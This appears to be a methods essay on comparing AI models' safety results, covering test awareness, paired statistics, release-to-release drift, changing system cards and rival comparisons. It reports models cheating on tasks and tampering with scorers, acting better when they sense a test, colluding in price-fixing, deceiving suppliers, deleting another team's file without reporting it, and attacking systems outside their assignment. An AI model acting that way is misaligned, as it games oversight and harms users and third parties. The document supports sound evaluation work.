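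The developer also chooses what to test. OpenAI developed another of its tests after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved during difficult hacking exercises. The test measures whether a model attacks equipment outside its assignment when it can't solve such an exercise. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match the test, although it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general. Even so, the test is based on a known failure of the older models.

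A comparison made on release day is unavoidably somewhat uneven, because users have spent months finding the old model's failures, while nobody outside the company has had much time with the new one. It is easy to write a test for the old model's best-known failure, but the new model's worst failure may not have been discovered yet. This is a good reason to look for outside tests from a few months after the release, and to trust a broad improvement more than a dramatic one on a single known problem.

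### When the new model notices the test

Evaluation awareness can produce an apparent gain with no change in how a model behaves in real use. Suppose two models both misbehave 10% of the time when they think a task is real and 2% of the time when they think it is a test. The old model recognises 10% of tests and the new one recognises 60%. Their measured failure rates are

old: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%

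new: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%

The developer would report a 43% reduction in misbehaviour, although customers would see none.

One way to check for this is to exclude items where a model's reasoning mentions a test. OpenAI did so for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable sibling of Astra. It had GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue old coding tasks from its own staff, then counted serious misbehaviour. GPT-6 Sol showed awareness of a test in 4.76% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.56%. Serious misbehaviour was 36% lower for GPT-6 Sol than for GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks, and 37% lower after excluding tasks where any of the tested models showed such awareness. Astra's improvement also remained after the same check. These results are reassuring, but the method can only exclude tasks where a model writes down its awareness.

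Another way is to tell the models about the test and see what changes. peralice took one coding environment with a tempting shortcut and added a line at the start of the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which the model took the shortcut changed as follows.

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

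Fable 5.2 cheated 40% less often than its predecessor when nobody mentioned a benchmark and 87% less often when somebody did, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on what the models believe about their situation. This result comes from a couple of days' work with one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, Fable 5.2 later cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. It had cheated only about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 on peralice's own benchmark, which uses obvious temptations, but peralice's impression is that the two models lie and overclaim about equally often.

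Researchers can also interfere with a model's internal activity. In 2025 Anthropic identified internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea that a situation was fake or a test, and suppressed them while the model worked. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent, so the model's good results probably depended in part on recognising tests. The figures that cheema collected for later Claude models are also based on such internal signs. To settle a comparison with its previous model, a developer would have to suppress the patterns in both models and see whether the gap between them remained. It would also need to suppress unrelated patterns equally strongly as a control, because any such interference can make a model behave oddly.

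Models don't always behave better when they recognise that they are in a simulation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, uses a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 often excused its misconduct on the ground that no real person would be harmed. It considered skipping a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If a new model misbehaves more than its predecessor in a simulation because it is better at spotting simulations, the test will exaggerate how much less safe the new model is.

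Published tests also become easier to recognise as they age, because a newer model may have read about them. Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details of the paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a trap. It ordered too little stock to qualify for wholesale prices and finished twelfth. Its result is hard to compare with that of an older model that had never seen the paper.

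### Paired differences

When both models face the same items, the right way to measure uncertainty is to look at the difference on each item. Let *f*ᵢ be 1 if the old model fails item *i* and 0 if it passes, and let *g*ᵢ be the same for the new model. The difference on that item is *d*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ. With *N* items, the improvement is the average of these differences, *d̄*, and an approximate 95% interval is

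*d̄* ± 1.96 × *s*_d / √*N*

where *s*_d is the standard deviation of the differences. This interval is usually narrower than one that treats the models' results as unrelated, because

*s*_d² = *s*_f² + *s*_g² − 2*s*_fg

The last term contains the covariance, *s*_fg, which is positive when the models tend to fail the same items. In that case, an analysis that ignores the pairing overstates the uncertainty because it omits this term.

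For example, suppose the old model fails 100 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails 80, an improvement of two percentage points. If the results are treated as unrelated, the interval runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points, so there might be no improvement. Now suppose both models fail 70 of the prompts, only the old one fails another 30, and only the new one fails another ten. The paired interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points, which excludes zero. Some prompts are hard for both models, and pairing stops their difficulty from counting as noise, since only the 40 prompts on which the models disagree bear on which is better.

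A developer can help readers by publishing the number of items that only the old model failed and the number that only the new one failed. If it publishes only the totals, readers can still calculate the widest plausible interval by assuming that the models never failed the same item.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol by giving both models the same 50,319 coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, in 42 tasks for GPT-6 Sol and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If no task produced a flag for both models, the difference is 24 flags, give or take about 20, so the 36% reduction could be anything from about 6% to 57%. The improvement is probably real, but serious flags are so rare that its size is very uncertain even with 50,319 tasks.

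Such intervals account only for chance, and only if the items are independent. Fifty prompts written from one template, or 50 tasks from one engineer's project, contain less information than 50 unrelated ones, so analysts should treat each template or project as a single unit when calculating uncertainty. The interval also does not account for the grader's mistakes, which matter a good deal when events are rare. If OpenAI's monitor wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000, about 25 flags for each model would be errors. The true numbers would then be 17 and 41, and the reduction would be closer to 60%.

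### Nine runs against four

Tests of agents often use small samples, because one run can take a long time and cost a lot. In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, for example, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

That is 75% against 33%, which looks like a large regression. Fisher's exact test asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if the choice of model made no difference. There were 13 runs with cartels among the 24. If chance alone had distributed them, the probability of exactly *k* falling to Fable 5 would be

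C(12, *k*) × C(12, 13 − *k*) / C(24, 13)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Adding this up for *k* = 9 to 12 gives 0.050. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.10. In other words, two equally collusive models would produce a gap this big about one time in ten.

This is some evidence that Fable 5 colludes more, but far from conclusive. The 95% interval for each rate is also wide, roughly 47% to 91% for Fable 5 and 14% to 61% for Opus 4.8. If Andon Labs had run each model 24 times and got the same percentages, the *p*-value would have been about 0.008.

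There is evidence in the same direction from five competitive games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Andon Labs calls this striking but notes that there were few games. It ran 24 more, presumably the 12 runs for each model, to get slightly stronger evidence.

Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so it had many more chances to collude. Andon Labs checked this and found that the share of emails about coordination was more than twice as high for Fable 5. The number of runs matters most to a business that wants to know how often its agent will end up in a cartel, while the share of emails is more informative for a researcher who wants to know whether the new model is more inclined to collude.

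Using Opus 4.8 as the baseline may have made the regression look larger. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published two weeks earlier, had described that model as a step forward in alignment, though it still joined cartels, if less than previous models did. If Opus 4.8's good result was partly luck, almost any successor would have looked worse. Andon Labs calls Fable 5 a partial step back towards the older models, and in Anthropic's broader behavioural tests the underlying model had scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 may collude more than Opus 4.8 when it runs a simulated business, but 24 runs are not enough to support the broader claim that it is "less aligned than Opus 4.8".

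Results of zero need the same care. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three newer models colluded in the four competitive games where they met. Even if cartels formed in half of all such games, four games would have a 6% chance of including none. But all three models deceived their suppliers (Opus 5.5, for instance, invented price histories), so a customer who read only that the models formed no cartels would get too favourable a picture.

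### Refusing more of everything

The last check is whether the new model also refuses more harmless requests. OpenAI's biology test covers harmful requests, harmless requests, and dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. The failure rates below come from the scores OpenAI published for the models without other safeguards.

| Failure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
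|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reply to a severe request | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe reply to a dual-use request | 7.4% | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 8.3% | 1.1% | 3.6% |

Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol gives far fewer unsafe replies but refuses about three times as many harmless requests. OpenAI mentions both changes and calls the increase in refusals modest. From GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol, refusals of harmless requests fell sharply while unsafe replies rose a little.

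Only making a model more cautious reduces unsafe replies but increases unnecessary refusals, while making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both. GPT-6 Sol is better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on all three measures, which points to better judgement over the two generations. Against GPT-5.6 Sol alone, the table can't show whether unsafe replies fell because of better judgement or extra caution, although the steepness of the fall suggests that caution isn't the whole explanation.

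Whether GPT-6 Sol's trade-off is good depends on what people ask and how much harm an unsafe reply could do. If there were ten severe requests for every 10,000 harmless biology questions, GPT-6 Sol would refuse 250 more of the harmless questions than GPT-5.6 Sol and prevent about half an unsafe reply, or roughly 450 extra refusals for each unsafe reply prevented. That many refusals may be acceptable if the unsafe reply would help somebody make a biological weapon, but would be far too many if it were a mildly offensive joke.

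## Following one developer's safety results over many releases

Developers usually compare a new model with the one before it. Even if each model in a series appears about as safe as the last, the latest can be much less safe than the first, because declines too small to detect in each comparison can add up.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer releases six models with failure rates of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%, and tests each on 500 prompts. A common way to check whether two rates differ by more than chance is to calculate

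*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, *p̄* is their average and *n* is the number of prompts per model. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96.

| Models compared | Failures out of 500 | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 10 and 15 | 1.0 |
| Second and third | 15 and 20 | 0.9 |
| Third and fourth | 20 and 25 | 0.8 |
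| Fourth and fifth | 25 and 30 | 0.7 |
| Fifth and sixth | 30 and 35 | 0.6 |
| First and sixth | 10 and 35 | 3.8 |

The developer can truthfully report five times in a row that it found no significant difference, while the failure rate more than triples.

"No significant difference" is weak evidence of equal safety when the test is small. The 95% interval for the first step runs from a fall of 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.9, so the data are compatible with a failure rate that has more than doubled. The developer would need about 3,800 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the step from 2% to 3%, or somewhat fewer if it compared the two models' results prompt by prompt.

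A stricter developer could set a limit in advance, say one percentage point, and release a model only if the interval rules out a larger rise. This is better, but the rises could still add up to almost five points over five releases if each model is compared only with the one before it.

Medicine has the same problem. In the US, companies can sell many medical devices by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which may have qualified the same way. The DePuy ASR hip implant reached American patients through this process, and its maker recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. In drug research, non-inferiority trials test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than an agreed margin. If each new drug becomes the comparison for the next, effectiveness can slip a little every time, which statisticians call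 biocreep. The usual protection is to compare new drugs with the best existing treatment instead of the latest.

### A possible case at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has results for four successive Instant models, the faster models in ChatGPT. On the test for sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.1 Instant failed 7.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 Instant 9.2%, GPT-5.3 Instant 15.5% and GPT-5.5 Instant 19.0%. OpenAI marked significant changes only between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, and it did not mark the rise from 15.5% to 19.0% as significant.

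The published scores are consistent with a test of about 116 to 120 conversations. If so, *z* is roughly 0.4, 1.5 and 0.7 for the three changes between consecutive models, but 2.6 for the change from the first model to the last. The overall decline is probably real, although a large decline in one category is more likely to occur by chance when there are eight, and three of the others improved over the same four models.

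OpenAI then updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for the August versions of its next models, reports failure rates on this test of 0.9% for the May update, 6.1% for the June update and 7.8% for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared Sol with the June update, the previous production model, and found no significant difference. Sol failed about nine times as often as the May update, a gap that chance would produce roughly one time in fifty. OpenAI's table shows this gap, but its written summary covers only the comparison with the June update.

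Some of the tests are even smaller. The extremism scores are consistent with a test of 53 conversations, of which GPT-5.3 Instant passed all and GPT-5.5 Instant failed three. For the May card, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which counts only the conversations where one model passes and the other fails. If the older model passed every conversation, the new one would have to fail at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level (2 × ½⁶ = 0.03, while five failures give 0.06). On a test of this size, a model could go from no failures to five, or 9%, and still count as comparable.

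### Why scores from different cards don't join

Since July 2026, OpenAI has warned against comparing scores across system cards, and it has good reasons. The warning applies to the obvious way of following a developer's safety results, which is to collect the scores from its old system cards and compare the first with the last.

OpenAI retires some of its safety tests. It announced in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it would soon stop publishing its standard test of disallowed content because recent models scored almost perfectly. It replaced its main jailbreak test before launching GPT-5.4 Thinking. With GPT-6 Astra, it dropped two prompt injection tests on which recent models had also scored almost perfectly. Retiring such tests makes sense for measuring progress, but a test that a model passes almost perfectly can still reveal a decline. GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 99.8% of attacks through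 connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email, while GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3%. Running an old test a few more times takes little effort and can catch a larger decline.

Tests that are kept from one release to the next also change. The table shows one example, the category for hateful content, across OpenAI's main reasoning models. The scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and higher is better.

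| Card | Result on hate | Models it connects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Separate categories for threatening and non-violent hate | None of the later models |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, direction only |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.1: 80.8%; GPT-5.2: 92.7%; GPT-5.4: 94.3%; GPT-5.5: 86.8% | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | First three scores unchanged; GPT-5.5: 100%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 98.2% | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
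| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Astra on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all safety tests | GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, direction only |

The scores stop being comparable at GPT-5.5. In April its hate score looked like a regression, but OpenAI investigated and attributed the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. By July OpenAI had merged hate with harassment, and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the combined category. All 24 scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the July table match April's to three decimal places, while seven of the eight for GPT-5.5 changed. OpenAI probably copied the older scores instead of retesting those models, so even within the July table it is safest to compare only GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models.

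GPT-5.5 has a score on both versions, but adding its 13.2-point difference to the older scores wouldn't make them comparable with the newer ones, because the difference varies by model and type of content. Between the May and August cards, the hate score rose by 17.3 points for GPT-5.5 Instant but by only 9.6 for GPT-5.3 Instant, and both models' gore scores fell. Astra may well handle hateful content better than GPT-5 did, since the biggest change between them was an improvement, but the cards don't support a figure for the whole period.

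Re-scoring can also reverse a comparison. On self-harm, GPT-5.5 scored 95.9% in April and 91.7% in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.5% is a small decline from the April score and an improvement on the July score. The July score is the better baseline, but a reader who knew only the April card would conclude that the newer model had become worse on self-harm.

OpenAI's estimates of failures in ordinary use have changed even more. In April it estimated that GPT-5.5 would violate the harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 replies, and in July it estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The July figure is 85% lower, but OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it ran both models through the July method. It had altered the method so much that it couldn't fairly check the April estimates either. The reviewer thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, similarly complained that many measurements throughout the card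 were incompatible with earlier cards.

### When a model's name doesn't identify the model

Comparing safety results over many releases also requires each name to refer to one model. In November 2025, OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two versions of GPT-5 Instant. The new model did better than the August version on every disallowed-content test but slightly worse than the October version on four of them. The claim that it was safer than GPT-5 Instant was therefore true for the August version but doubtful for the October one. From August 2026, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at the same time, one in ChatGPT and the other in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

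OpenAI at least disclosed those versions. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied how well outsiders can track the changes developers make after release, whether to the model itself or to its system prompt, filters or routing. They scored nine developers that sell access to their models through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model, and seven companies that host models. The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs and safety tests, plus four more for hosts. One author scored every company using public documents and ordinary API access, collecting more than 270 pieces of evidence, and the other checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Where every company scored zero, they searched for counterexamples.

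Six of the nine developers publish safety comparisons between versions, and seven publish numerical safety results. But on three questions no company scored at all:

- None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering through the API is the one in a published safety evaluation.
- None ties its content policy to particular model versions.
- None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses exactly which version the chatbot is using.

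Developers often offer an alias, a permanent name that points to whichever version they currently recommend. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over 19 months. A customer who used that name throughout would have switched models repeatedly without changing any code, and a safety comparison that used it could be out of date within weeks.

The study measures disclosure, so it doesn't show how often developers secretly change a model or whether such changes make it less safe. A single scorer could also have misjudged some borderline cases. Still, the zeros are persuasive, because one good counterexample would have overturned any of them. Anthropic came closest on naming, because it now gives its models fixed identifiers. It also reported that it had tested the final version of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of the dangerous-capability figures it gave were the highest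 from several internal versions. The hosting company Replicate goes further by giving each version an identifier calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed. That works for models whose files Replicate holds, and suggests that the obstacle for other companies isn't mainly technical.

### Comparing generations on matched tasks

Even with stable models and a stable test, comparing generations of agents is hard because the older model may be too weak to carry out the harmful task. For example, an agent that can't install software packages can't install a malicious one, so a successor that can install them may look less safe only because it is more capable.

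In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) deal with this by pairing each of their 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin that requires similar work. They ran each task and its twin four times with each combination of model and harness, and used software to check files, logs and databases for signs of harm. To compare two generations, they kept only the combinations of task and harness in which both models completed the harmless twin all four times. They counted a combination as harmful if the model caused harm in any of its four attempts at the risky task.

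| | Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched combinations | 812 | 719 |
| Harm from the old model only | 310 | 227 |
| Harm from the new model only | 5 | 7 |
| Harm from both | 388 | 176 |

Overall, the share of combinations in which the models caused harm fell from 86% to 48% for Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, and from 56% to 25% for Opus. Where both generations caused harm, the newer one did so in fewer of its four attempts. For Opus, that rate fell from 95% to about 77%. The improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller. In the 465 of their 812 matched combinations where both caused harm, the rate fell from 94% to 89%.

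The combinations aren't fully independent, because the same task can appear with several harnesses, but that can't explain a split of 227 to 7. A bigger concern is that, in the simplest harness, Opus 4.6 ran without extended thinking and Opus 4.8 ran with it. Feng and colleagues also ran Opus 4.8 both ways and found harm in 27% of runs without thinking and 23% with it, though they also changed the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. The four-point difference suggests that the settings account for only a small part of the gain.

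Matching two models at a time doesn't solve the problem of drift, because each pair will have a different set of matched tasks and the results can't simply be added together. A comparison over five generations needs tasks that all five models can do, and the weakest model will limit how many there are.

### Anchor models and frozen tests

A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping one fixed model, called an anchor model, and a private set of test items that it never changes. For each release, it tests the anchor, the previous model and the new model on these items, with the same settings and the same grader. Comparing the new model with the previous one shows what changed in this release, and comparing it with the anchor shows how far the series has moved.

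In the example at the start of this section, the first model would be the anchor. The second and third models would still pass, with *z* of 1.0 and 1.9 against the anchor, but the fourth would fail, with *z* of 2.6. The developer would notice the drift at a failure rate of 5%, two releases before the rate reached 7%. The developer could also limit the total rise above the anchor, and this limit wouldn't reset with each release.

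The anchor can also reveal changes in the test. If the anchor's files and settings haven't changed but its failure rate rises from 2% to 4%, the most likely cause is a change in the grader or the harness. The developer shouldn't just subtract two points from every model's rate, because a new grader can shift models' scores by different amounts, as OpenAI's hate scores suggest. It should save every model's replies so that it can run new graders on old replies.

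Comparing each new model only with the first can hide a later decline in safety. If failures fall from 7% to 2% and then climb back to 6%, the latest model still beats the first. Also comparing each new model with the safest earlier one would reveal the decline. On OpenAI's test of sexual content involving minors, the safest earlier model would have been the May update of GPT-5.5 Instant.

Re-testing an anchor takes a modest amount of computing for a large developer. Feng and colleagues' experiment took about 4,763 hours of running time for 51 combinations of model and harness, or roughly 93 hours each. With eight runs at a time, re-testing one anchor in one harness would take about half a day. Keeping the anchor available is a bigger commitment, since the developer has to store it securely and maintain software that can run it for years. Outsiders depend on the developer to do this. Anthropic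 withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, and customers of Amazon's cloud service could use it only until September. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study also have terms that ban or may discourage independent benchmarking.

Frozen tests also have drawbacks. A test from 2024 would contain little about agents that control a computer, and a grader frozen in April 2026 would have kept penalising GPT-5.5 for translations that OpenAI permits. Keeping the items secret makes it harder for models to train on them, but it also prevents readers from checking their quality, and the developer may still learn from repeated results what to train for. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating tests or giving qualified outsiders access to private ones, which would limit what the developer can learn from repeated results but not eliminate the problem. When a frozen test becomes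 too dated, the developer can introduce a new one and run several models on both for a few releases before dropping the old one, so that readers can see whether the two agree.

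## Checking a comparison with rival models

A developer usually uses a rival's model through a paid API and can't see how the rival trained it or what filters the API applies. It also knows its own models far better. Comparing its model with a rival's therefore involves choices that a comparison with its own earlier models mostly avoids, and each choice can unintentionally favour one side.

| Choice | How it can tilt the result |
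|---|---|
| Rivals and versions | Old, small or cheap rivals make the new model look better |
| Access route | A model tested in its own app may have filters and instructions that a rival tested through an API lacks |
| Harness | Models tend to work best in their own developer's harness, but a model that struggles with the tools can look safe because it fails at the harmful task |
| Safeguards on or off | Leaving them on favours developers with strict filters; switching them off favours developers that rely on training |
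| Refusals and fallbacks | Counting blocked requests as refusals helps strict filters on harmful requests and hurts them on harmless ones |
| Number of attempts | Few attempts favour a model that fails rarely but on anything; many favour a model with a few fixed weak spots |
| Author of the test | Attacks found on one developer's models make those models look worse; rules written by a developer make its models look better |
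| Judge | A judge that misreads one model's way of refusing makes that model look worse |

### Google has no single cheating rate

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

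| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Suppose another developer's new model cheats in 16% of runs. The developer could truthfully say that it cheats about a quarter as often as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, or that it cheats twice as often as Google's Gemini 4 Neon. "Safer than Google's models" would therefore be false, and "safer than Google's model" would be meaningless unless the developer named the model. Comparisons with Anthropic's models also depend on which one is chosen, though to a lesser extent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest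 cheating rates, but Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon.

The choice of rivals depends on the purpose of the comparison. A customer needs a comparison with the models it could buy for the same job at a similar price, while a claim to lead the field requires one with the strongest current model from each competitor. The date of the comparison also matters. The tracker's four newest reports are dated 12 to 18 November 2026, so even a careful comparison from the start of that month would have been out of date before the month ended.

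Small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's rate is also uncertain, so Opus 5.5 probably cheats less than Neon, but the difference could be due to chance. The gap between Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too wide for chance to explain.

Testing more rivals also gives a developer more chances to find one that it beats by luck. Twelve models make 66 pairs. If all were equally safe, about three pairs would still show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, publishes an *Alignment Leaderboard* that corrects for this by dividing the 5% by the number of pairs. With 12 models, a difference counts as significant only if its *p*-value is below about 0.0008.

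### Access, harness and safeguards

A refusal can come from the model itself or from software that blocks the request before the model reads it. The two look alike to a user, but only the model's own refusal is evidence about its training. The blocking software may also differ between an app and an API. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that separates API refusals from model refusals and gives credit for answering harmless requests.

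The access route can even determine whether a model is included in the comparison. Anyone who used Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests under that rule. A tester with secret safety prompts would face the same decision, and a ranking that left out Fable 5 would not show whether its top model was safer than Fable 5.

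Some testers run each model in its own developer's harness. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. The results apply directly to a customer who would use those combinations, but a researcher can't tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the harness. Using the same harness for every model can also be unfair, because one of them may have been trained in a very similar one.

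Testers often switch safeguards off to find out what the model itself would do. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives this as the reason for disabling Astra's filters against hacking. That makes sense for studying a model's inclinations, but an outsider generally can't do it without the developer's help. A company that tests its own model with the filters off and a rival through the ordinary API will therefore make the rival look better on misuse. If both sets of filters stay on, the test compares the products rather than the models themselves.

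That second comparison is useful because attackers, and governments worried about them, care about the whole product. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It ranked their safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

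### When another model answers

Fable 5's filters screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead. Through the API, testers got a refusal and had to decide whether to send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how testers of the model's capabilities handled these refusals.

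Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first in its general index, counting all the answers, including those from Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks. Vals AI, another benchmarking company, published scores with and without refusals counted as failures. Counting them as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the rank from second to 94th.

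Agents' Last Exam separated out the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone. This took some work because Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5. Across all tasks, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%, so the scoring rule doubled the gap from 1 to 2 percentage points.

The blended score measures the performance customers will get if they use the fallback, and a score that counts refusals as failures is better for customers who won't. Scores on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone come closest to measuring the model itself, as long as the testers judge its rivals on the same tasks. But the filter removes particular subjects, such as biology, so those scores can't show how Fable 5 would do on them.

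In a safety test, the direction of the effect depends on the kind of request. In an invented example, a filter diverts 80 of 100 harmful requests to an older model. The new model gives unsafe answers to two of the 20 requests it receives, and the older one to four of its 80.

| Scoring rule | Unsafe answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted requests count as refusals | 2 of 100 | 2% |
| The older model's answers count | 6 of 100 | 6% |
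| Only the new model's own answers count | 2 of 20 | 10% |

A rival that fails 5% of the time loses under the first rule and wins under the other two. If the requests were harmless, counting a diverted request as a refusal would make it a failure, so the same filter would make the new model look worse. Testers should publish the number of diverted requests along with the scores so that readers can work out the effect of another rule.

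### How many attempts?

The previous sections gave cases where more attempts changed the size of a gap. In a peer comparison they can also reverse the order. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Suppose attacks on model A have a 2% chance of success in every scenario, while attacks on model B always succeed in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest.

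| Attempts per scenario | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 15 | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

Model A is safer against an attacker who tries once, and model B is safer against one who keeps trying. A developer that publishes only one column can choose the one in which its model looks safer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on AI testing and safety, recommends that testers set the number of attempts in advance, though publishing several columns is even better.

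It is easy to confuse a success rate per attempt with a success rate over several attempts. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, attackers broke Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4% of attempts, the highest rate of 24 models. On the company's prompt injection benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 94.3% of the time. Anthropic reported a rate of 7.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5, also for 15 attempts. Somebody who compared that figure with Nemotron's 11.4% would think the two models nearly equal.

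### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

All eight choices came up in the 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It used the Claude models through a public API, usually with reasoning turned on, and both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models.

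The results didn't produce an overall winner. The Claude models were best at obeying a product's standing instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke factual errors, they declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more wrong. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a goal. Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests with reasoning than without it.

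OpenAI had written or chosen all these tests, which affected the results in opposite directions. For the test of conflicting instructions, its red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had found prompts that worked on particular OpenAI models. OpenAI then ran the same prompts on Claude. It acknowledges that this was expected to favor Claude, much as a test built from a predecessor's failures favors the new model.

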